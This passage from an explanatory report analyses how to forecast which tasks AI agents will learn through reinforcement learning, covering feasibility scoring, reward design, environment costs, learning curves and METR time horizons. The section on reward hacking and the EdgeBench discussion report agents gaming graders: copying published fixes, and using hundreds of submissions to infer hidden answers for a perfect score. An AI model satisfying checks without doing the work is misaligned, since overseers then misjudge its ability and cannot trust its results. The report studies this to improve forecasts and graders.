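Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Occupation scores from any two of the three models correlated at about 0.97, and scores for single tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. The result therefore hardly depends on which model does the rating, but the ratings could still be wrong, since models trained on much the same text may share misconceptions about jobs such as railroad conductor.

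Physical tasks probably account for part of this agreement, because each model gives a zero to more than 40% of tasks and they rarely disagree about which ones. This effect can be large. In the comparison with the 2024 index, the correlation is 0.91 across all tasks but 0.38 among those that pass the physical gate. When people instead of a language model supply the ratings for the 2024 index, the same restriction lowers the correlation from 0.85 to −0.10. The two indices therefore agree much less about which office work an agent will learn, which matters most for forecasting, than about which physical tasks it can't do.

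One version of the paper's abstract says that the researchers validated the rubric against confirmed cases of deployment. But the conclusion lists validation against observed automation as a next step, and the checks reported in detail compare the scores only with other models' scores and with the 2024 index. Known cases may have helped the researchers design the rubric, but that wouldn't show that agents learn high-scoring tasks sooner. For now, the index is best read as a detailed statement of the theory that agents will learn checkable, easily simulated work first, not as evidence for it.

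Equal weighting is also a problem because it lets high scores make up for a very low score on something essential to training. If nobody could check the payslips, payroll's verification score would fall from 9 to 1 and reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. Yet the index would fall only from 76 to 65, still well above the average for digital tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be checked perfectly but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated perfectly but not checked. That argument better supports letting the lowest of the essential scores limit the total.

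Such lopsided tasks seem to be uncommon in the data. All the scores except tool access tend to rise and fall together, and one common factor accounts for 69% of the variation, so different weights would probably change few rankings. But the same model gives all eight scores in one response, so a general bias in favour of a task may have raised all of them.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores about 19,000 O*NET tasks using Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Its criteria include how much tacit knowledge a task needs and how much data exists about it. It ranks management among the most exposed occupations, along with science and engineering, whereas the RL Feasibility Index ranks executives below every other level of seniority. Both could be right, because they measure different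 kinds of exposure, but they give opposite impressions of how soon agents will learn management tasks.

The index also gives no dates. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that it identifies where reinforcement learning can be used, while labour costs and investment determine when. Raters may count methods that are up to five years away, so a high score can describe a task that a laboratory could train a model to do today or one that first needs a better grader.

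### How the reward can make a task trainable

A developer can make a task trainable without changing the task itself, by changing how the environment scores it. Surge AI built office tasks that typically take 25 to 40 or more turns and involve spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. A program checks the final result against several criteria. When the model had to meet all of them to earn a reward, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, earned any reward on only 16.8% of the training tasks, given four attempts at each. A smaller model with 35 billion parameters did so on 2.4%. Surge AI then made the reward equal to the share of criteria met, and the larger model's figure rose to 82.7%.

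For example, suppose a task has ten criteria and four attempts meet 5, 6, 8 and 6 of them. A pass-or-fail reward scores all four as zero, so there is no difference between them to learn from. With partial credit, the average score is 0.625, and training reinforces the third attempt because it scored 0.8.

The increase from 16.8% to 82.7% overstates how many tasks became useful for training, because a task counts as soon as any attempt earns anything. If every attempt meets the same three easy criteria and fails the rest, the task yields a reward but still no difference to learn from. (Surge AI also reports that the average reward per task rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The first of these figures can't cover all the tasks, since the average could not exceed 0.168 if only 16.8% of them earned anything.)

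The final model's success rate rose by 17.3 percentage points on held-out tasks of the same kind and by 3.5 to 9.6 points on three outside benchmarks. In one category of office tasks, it rose from 0% to 16.5%. The untrained model had often collected the right information and then stopped without writing the required file, so it was closer to success than one would guess from its pass rate. These gains include the effect of an earlier stage of supervised training, which Surge AI added because the untrained model succeeded too rarely. The company sells such environments, and it did not report results for a model trained to the end on the pass-or-fail reward.

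When no program can check any of the work, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model or a person applies. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* (2026), a talk by another vendor, describes training on rubrics that change as the model improves, with new criteria drawn from the differences between its attempts. These rubrics did better than fixed ones written by people and were harder to exploit. A rubric for the supplier negotiation might reward the agent for finding out the other side's deadline or keeping its own limit secret. That would make the task trainable, but the agent would learn the rubric author's idea of good negotiation.

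### When the agent learns the check instead of the work

An agent that satisfies the check without doing the work, which is called *reward hacking*, gets the same reward as one that does the work. For example, an agent repairing software might search the web for the published fix or copy the developers' later repair from the project's version history. In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected views for Epoch AI from 18 people at laboratories and environment companies, and resistance to reward hacking was the quality these people most consistently asked for.

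A hack need not be deliberate or complicated. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, studied it with writing tasks such as producing exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words, each starting with a different letter. The reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where the hidden score rewards a particular word that the instructions never mention. Suppose w is 0.3 and the visible score is the share of the three rules that the text follows. A text that follows all three but lacks the word earns 0.70. One that breaks a rule but contains the word earns 0.77, so training favours the worse answer to the question the model was asked.

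False successes are most likely to mislead a forecaster on hard tasks. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at any task fool the check without solving the task. If the model solves a task in 40% of attempts, about one rewarded attempt in 21 is a hack, which does little harm at first. If it solves the task only once in 1,000 attempts, about 20 of every 21 rewarded attempts are hacks. Training then mostly reinforces the hack, and the pass rate may climb just as it would if the model were learning the task. Sudden improvement is therefore most likely to be false on the tasks where it would be most newsworthy.

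A forecast of whether an agent will do the work should count hacks as failures. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 10% to 60%, and experts who inspect 100 of the passing attempts find that 50 are genuine. The true success rate is then about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly six points because the experts inspected only 100 attempts. This estimate ignores good work that the check wrongly rejects. A prediction of "at least 40%" would match the pass rate even though the agent does the work only about 30% of the time. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR counted cheating.

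Reward hacking can also later make a forecast wrong in the other direction. When developers find and close the hack, the pass rate may collapse, and a task that seemed learned then counts as unsolved again. An environment company founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of finding and closing hacks.

### What laboratories pay for

A trainable task will stay untrained if nobody builds an environment for it. Software repair had a great advantage because programmers had already recorded their work in a form that developers could convert into environments. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, started with about 450,000 code changes from GitHub. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it, and if everything that worked before still worked. It also filtered out changes for other reasons, such as poor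 descriptions. This left only 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the total, but an automatic process produced them all. Few other professions keep millions of records that contain a problem, its solution and a test of whether the solution works.

In other fields, people have to build the environment. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Most tasks inside an environment cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

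Training on a task can cost more than writing it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. If a laboratory reuses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to save money on tasks that will use so much computing, and they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were still mostly below that by early 2026. Erdil and colleagues sell expensive tasks, and they price computing at what a customer pays, which is probably more than it costs the laboratory.

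With these figures, an environment with a $300,000 software copy and 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1.3 million to build and $2.4 million to use. The total of $3.7 million equals about 50 years of pay at $75,000 a year. That is cheap for a job that hundreds of thousands of people do but expensive for one that a few dozen do, even if both get the same score on the RL Feasibility Index. Narrow agents can cost far less. Corbitt estimates in *How to Train Your Agent* that an agent for searching email took about $80 of computing and a week of engineering. It answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's larger o3 model.

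Laboratories' choices can therefore change the order in which agents learn tasks. Karpathy made this point in a 2026 talk, saying that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because of what OpenAI put into the training data (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). Mathematics and coding came first. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the strongest growth in business tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which are valuable and fairly easy to grade. They also saw growing interest in longer tasks that span several programs.

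Outsiders can follow some of this through the companies that supply environments. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and the data company Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). But spending figures seldom show which tasks a laboratory is buying. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments. Laboratories also build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

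The buyers' own rule for choosing tasks is more informative. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks the current model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks the model can't yet solve, and dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. An outsider with access to the model can apply the same rule. If the model now completes a valuable office task about once in 50 attempts, and the task has a dependable check, it is a good candidate for the next round of training.

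## Can a learning curve be forecast from its early part?

Once training has started, a forecaster can also watch how the score changes. If early scores predict later ones, a laboratory can abandon a poor run before paying for all of it, or estimate what a run twice as long would achieve.

Two kinds of curve are called learning curves. A *training curve* plots performance against the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For the repair agent, it would show the share of bugs fixed after 10, 20 or 60 training steps. A *within-task curve* plots the agent's progress on one task over time, with the weights fixed. It would show how many tests pass after one, two or twelve hours of work on a single project. During that work the agent improves only through the files it has edited, the notes it keeps and the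 feedback it has seen, and it normally starts the next project without them.

### The S-curve of a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study training curves. They describe the average pass rate R after an amount of compute C with the formula

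R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a run starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. The pass rate is 0.40 after 1,000 hours, 0.45 after 2,000, 0.50 after 4,000 and 0.54 after 8,000. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

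The researchers tested the formula by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding roughly the first 1,500 because very early scores made the fits unstable. The scores from the second half closely followed the extrapolated curve. The method also worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted up to 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. When the researchers repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about ±0.02.

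The fitted ceiling helps in choosing between training methods, because the method that is ahead early in training may end up behind. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. In another comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

These forecasts are for an average over 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. They cover only stable training methods and single written answers, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work. A curve of this kind never turns down, so it would not have fitted the success rate of Luo and colleagues' repair agent, which peaked and then fell. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model would have been even harder to forecast, because a curve fitted to the long flat stretch before its sudden success could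 not have shown whether or when the rise would come.

### A straight line or an S?

In the example above, each doubling from 1,000 to 4,000 hours adds 0.05, so a forecaster with only those three scores could as reasonably fit a straight line on the logarithmic scale as an S-curve. The two forecasts would be hard to tell apart at 8,000 hours, where the line gives 0.55 and the S-curve 0.54, but at 64,000 hours the line gives 0.70 and the S-curve 0.59.

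*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used a straight line because most runs within its compute budgets covered only the early part of the S-shaped curve. It also found that models that predicted text better after pretraining scored higher after RL, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. This helps predict a model's final performance, but not necessarily how much RL will add.

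In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both shapes fitted the early scores almost perfectly, and nothing in those scores indicated which shape each copy would follow later. After step 200, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

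The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning. Programming made up only a small part of one copy's training, and neither copy was trained on planning. Forecasts of how training will affect subjects other than the one it focuses on are therefore less reliable, even at only twice the compute.

### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

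Even when a learning curve is predictable, further training may be too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) argues that this will soon be true of RL. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to think about each answer raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The line for RL compute is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a hundredfold increase in thinking. (The rounded percentages give a factor nearer 4,000.) OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fits the estimate. Over the training of o1 and o3, RL compute grew about 10,000-fold and accuracy rose from 26% to 88%.

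Laboratories could afford such increases because RL started as a tiny part of the the total training cost. If RL's cost rises from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, the total rises by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 times the cost of pretraining to 11 times. Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling of RL ended.

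Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer attempts. But it objects that the slope comes from a few points on charts that give no absolute amounts of compute, and that better methods can change it. The training method that Khatri and colleagues recommend has more than twice the slope of GRPO, although they measured it at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Epoch AI also objects that long attempts don't stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost.

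The results from 2026 do not settle the dispute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, with smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. This shows that a large developer can make RL predictable. But the result also fits Ord's description, since each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Meta counts training steps, which cannot be compared with the compute used for pretraining or longer answers.

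Ord's slope is probably less of an obstacle to predicting which tasks agents will learn next than it sounds. It describes further training in competition mathematics, where OpenAI had already trained heavily. Training in a new kind of environment starts near the bottom of its own curve, where a little training can still bring gains, as the improvements Mehta and colleagues got from only 1,700 tasks suggest. If Ord is right, laboratories have more reason to spend on new environments instead of repeating the old ones.

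### How an agent improves during one long task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, measures learning curves within individual tasks. The group built 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, among the tasks for which the group recorded this. Five models each worked on every task for 12 hours, usually three times. These runs, along with longer runs and other experiments, totaled about 38,000 hours. The agents could test their own work and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback. The curve shows the best score so far, from 0 to 100.

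Single curves were irregular, but the average over all 134 tasks closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

This *log-sigmoid* is the formula for training curves with the starting score set to zero and compute replaced by hours. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half of it, and β is the slope. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 3 hours and a slope of 1, the score is 60 / (1 + 3/6.5) ≈ 41 after 6.5 hours and 60 / (1 + 3/12) = 48 after 12 hours.

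The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours only and forecast the rest. The typical error was below one point for each of the five models, but this accuracy was easier to achieve because the averages changed little in the second half. The table compares the actual scores with a much cruder forecast, a straight line on a logarithmic time scale through the scores at 4 and 6 hours.

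| Model | Score at 6 hours | Score at 12 hours | Crude forecast for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.0 | 31.0 | 32.2 |

The crude forecast is off by 0.8 points on average and by 1.5 at worst. It is too high for four of the five models, as expected if the curves are bending towards a ceiling. The log-sigmoid is more accurate, but forecasting over less than a doubling of time is not a hard test.

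Forecasts much further ahead depend on the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early scores. A curve with a ceiling of 70, a midpoint of 4.4 hours and a slope of 0.77 stays within one point of the example above from hour 3 to hour 12, but by hour 72 it reaches 63 while the example reaches 58. The log-sigmoid also fits 28-hour averages over 80 tasks and 72-hour averages over 18 tasks, but the researchers fitted the whole curve after the fact in both cases, so these fits are not forecasts.

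### Why the average might follow this curve

The explanation in *EdgeBench* treats a task as a network of small pieces, each worth part of the score. Finishing one piece helps with others. In a software task, for instance, the agent can find later bugs more easily once the program runs at all. If finished pieces help unfinished ones to about the same degree throughout the network, progress depends only on how many there are of each:

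rate of progress = β × x × (1 − x)

where x is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has. With β = 1, the rate is 0.09 when x is 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%. The agent is slow at first because it has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The rate is per unit of logarithmic time because the researchers assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid.

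One experiment supports the idea that agents build on earlier work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on 17 tasks when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result.

The good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid, and the researchers say they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism. The same average curve can also arise without gradual progress on any single task. Suppose each of 100 tasks scores zero until the agent suddenly solves it, and the agent solves 25 within the first hour, 25 more by the third and 25 more by the ninth. The average score at those times is then 25, 50 and 75, which exactly matches a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 3 hours and a slope of 1.

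### Faster learning with each generation

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which all the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points, and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. It grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The three-month figure comes from a line through the two leading models at each date. In later models, a larger share of submissions improved on the best score so far, so submitting more often does not explain the trend.

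Like the better-known trend in the length of tasks that agents complete, this one describes past releases and gives no reason why the pace should last. It cannot last long on this scale, because a model that gains 30 points in two hours could double that gain once, but a second doubling would take it past 100. The measure also uses clock time, so a model that runs faster may count as a faster learner. The trend shows that progress on long tasks had not stalled by the spring of 2026, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from RL compute, which is what Ord's argument is about.

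### Which task falls next?

Even a perfect forecast of the average gives very little information about individual tasks. Suppose an agent either solves or fails each of 100 tasks, and a forecaster correctly predicts that its average success rate will rise from 41% to 48%. If the agent still solves every task it solved before, it will learn seven of the other 59. About 341 million sets of seven would produce the same average, and a forecaster who picked one of the 59 at random would have a 12% chance of picking a task the agent learns.

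Individual curves in *EdgeBench* contain long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the error of the log-sigmoid fit shrinks steadily as more tasks are averaged. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the score noticeably. The largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, after the agent found that one part of the analysis was limiting its score. The score for that part rose from 64 to 89, which added about 7 points to the total at a weight of 0.30. No one could have predicted from the earlier scores that the agent was about to find the right part to work on.

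A jump can also come from reward hacking. While developing the tasks, the researchers saw an agent use more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers to a fluid dynamics problem. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution that modelled the physics scored 0.165. They revised or removed tasks where they found such tricks.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that group averages can also mislead about how long an agent should keep working. The paper compares a single long session with independent attempts, using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If someone makes eleven equally good attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the eleventh with odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing. On 14 open-ended problems, four agents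 often improved faster than this at first, but all four were improving more slowly than this by 100 million tokens. Leading human contestants in programming competitions lasting 10 to 14 days gained more with each doubling of time.

An agent should start again at the point where it falls behind independent attempts. On a problem about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues found this point at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing a budget of 100 million among three sessions. The best of three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, or odds of more than 4 to 1, and beat the best of ten short sessions by 355. One long session therefore did better than ten short ones, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. But the turning point was somewhere else on the average curve for that group of problems, so they had to measure the whole curve for the problem itself.

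Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts from training curves were less accurate for single benchmarks than for the average across benchmarks. A benchmark is itself an average over many problems, so forecasts for single problems would probably be even less accurate. For a single problem, a short trial run like the one Zhou and colleagues used is more informative than the overall curve, because it measures that problem directly. No one appears to have shown that the early part of a learning curve on a long agent task can be used to predict when the next jump will come. Liu and colleagues leave the easier problem of predicting when progress will slow to future work.

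## Can these predictions be turned into dates?

Learning curves plot performance against training steps or hours of work, so forecasting a date requires a trend over calendar time. The best-known such trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, considered the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable systems.

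### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The suite behind its estimates in the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

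METR then pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after two and eight hours give √(2 × 8), or four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

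Next, an agent attempts each task six times. METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure, after people have checked suspicious ones for cheating. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is 50% when t = h, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 12-hour horizon then succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours, 36% of those that take 24 hours and 20% of those that take 60 hours.

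Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues measured the horizon of 12 leading models on 170 tasks. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. They calculated that at this rate agents would reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

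In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because two versions of GPT-4 now scored lower and GPT-5 scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated pace therefore depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

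Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table projects forward from that figure using METR's three doubling times.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |

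In the third column, a tenfold rise is log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That takes about 13 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 23 months if each takes seven.

The starting point is much less certain than it appears in the table. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models now solve most of the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting.

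The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Most errors of this kind affect all models alike, so they move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be affected if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

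Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. Multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. A trend that includes the easier stretch could therefore overestimate later progress. But growth stayed fast past 30 minutes. On the revised suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. Those two models alone give a doubling time of 3.7 months.

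Some evidence also suggests that the pace has risen since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to a four-month doubling time, this would cut the wait for a tenfold rise from 13 months to between 4 and 10. The estimate isn't based on time horizons, though, and outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

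### Other kinds of work

An agent's horizon depends heavily on the type of task. METR's comparison of domains, as summarised in PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning, and far shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Those levels are out of date, but the growth rates are still of interest. Horizons doubled every four to seven months in all these domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

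Part of the variation comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. A repair that takes a maintainer two hours may therefore count as a task of 10 to 36 hours. If task length doubles every four months, that makes the forecast date 9 to 17 months later.

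Similar choices affect comparisons between benchmarks. Time horizons from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have been almost four times as long as METR's and have doubled about every five months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* offers several reasons for the difference, including how the human completion times were obtained. Language models estimated WeirdML's times for a researcher working without AI, whereas METR timed real people and let them use language models on some tasks.

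The largest gap is between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Judging by another of Naam's comparisons, the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The benchmark-based horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, rather than measured directly by METR.

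Naam acknowledges that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve described earlier, that alone would make its 80% horizon a fifth as long. Accounting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to between six and seven times.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as Naam's, if less dramatically. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

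In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models had to design a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best models' work had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so for now there is no doubling time to extrapolate.

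### Adjusting the date for a particular task

The simplest way to date a specific task is to treat it as if it were longer than it is. Let L be its length in expert hours, H the current horizon and D the doubling time. If the task is k times harder than a typical METR task of the same length, the wait is

D × log₂(k × L / H)

Take a software migration that would need 48 hours of expert work, with a horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of four months. With k = 1, the wait is 4 × log₂(4), or 8 months. If the user needs 80% reliability instead of 50%, k is about 5 and the wait rises to 17 months. The added delay depends only on k and the doubling time:

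| k | Added delay, 4-month doubling | Added delay, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 20 months | 35 months |

Even large adjustments add only about one to three years, because the horizon grows exponentially. If METR's tasks are ten times easier than real work, the same abilities should arrive about a year later on the fast trend and about two years later on the slow one.

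The earlier sections give three reasons to raise k: the result is hard to check, the current model almost never succeeds, or nobody can simulate the setting. These features tend to occur together, as the scores in the RL Feasibility Index showed, so multiplying a separate factor for each can overstate the delay. For example, three factors of three multiply to 27, which adds 19 months at four months per doubling. If all three features reflect the same underlying difficulty, the right factor is closer to three and the delay is about six months. k can also be below one if a laboratory has just bought a thousand environments for this kind of task.

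Nobody appears to have calibrated such factors against the dates when agents learned particular tasks. Naam's ratios come closest, but they compare whole collections of work and don't separate the effect of checkability from the effects of poor instructions or missing context.

It is also unclear whether k stays constant. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as changing surroundings and limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both kinds, which supports a fixed delay. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons every seven, a 33-fold gap becomes an 80-fold gap within a year, and the delay keeps growing. Four months of one company's data can't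 settle whether k is constant, but the answer matters more for long-range dates than the exact size of today's gap.

### Why the trend might continue, slow down or speed up

A straight line on a graph gives no reason to expect it to stay straight. Several people have therefore looked for a mechanism.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, began with a puzzle in METR's data. The horizons at 50% and 80% success double at almost the same rate, although 80% seems a much harder standard to improve on. Ududec, of the UK AI Security Institute, divides a task into n steps that the agent must all get right. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, which can also be written as

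success = e^(−total surprisal)

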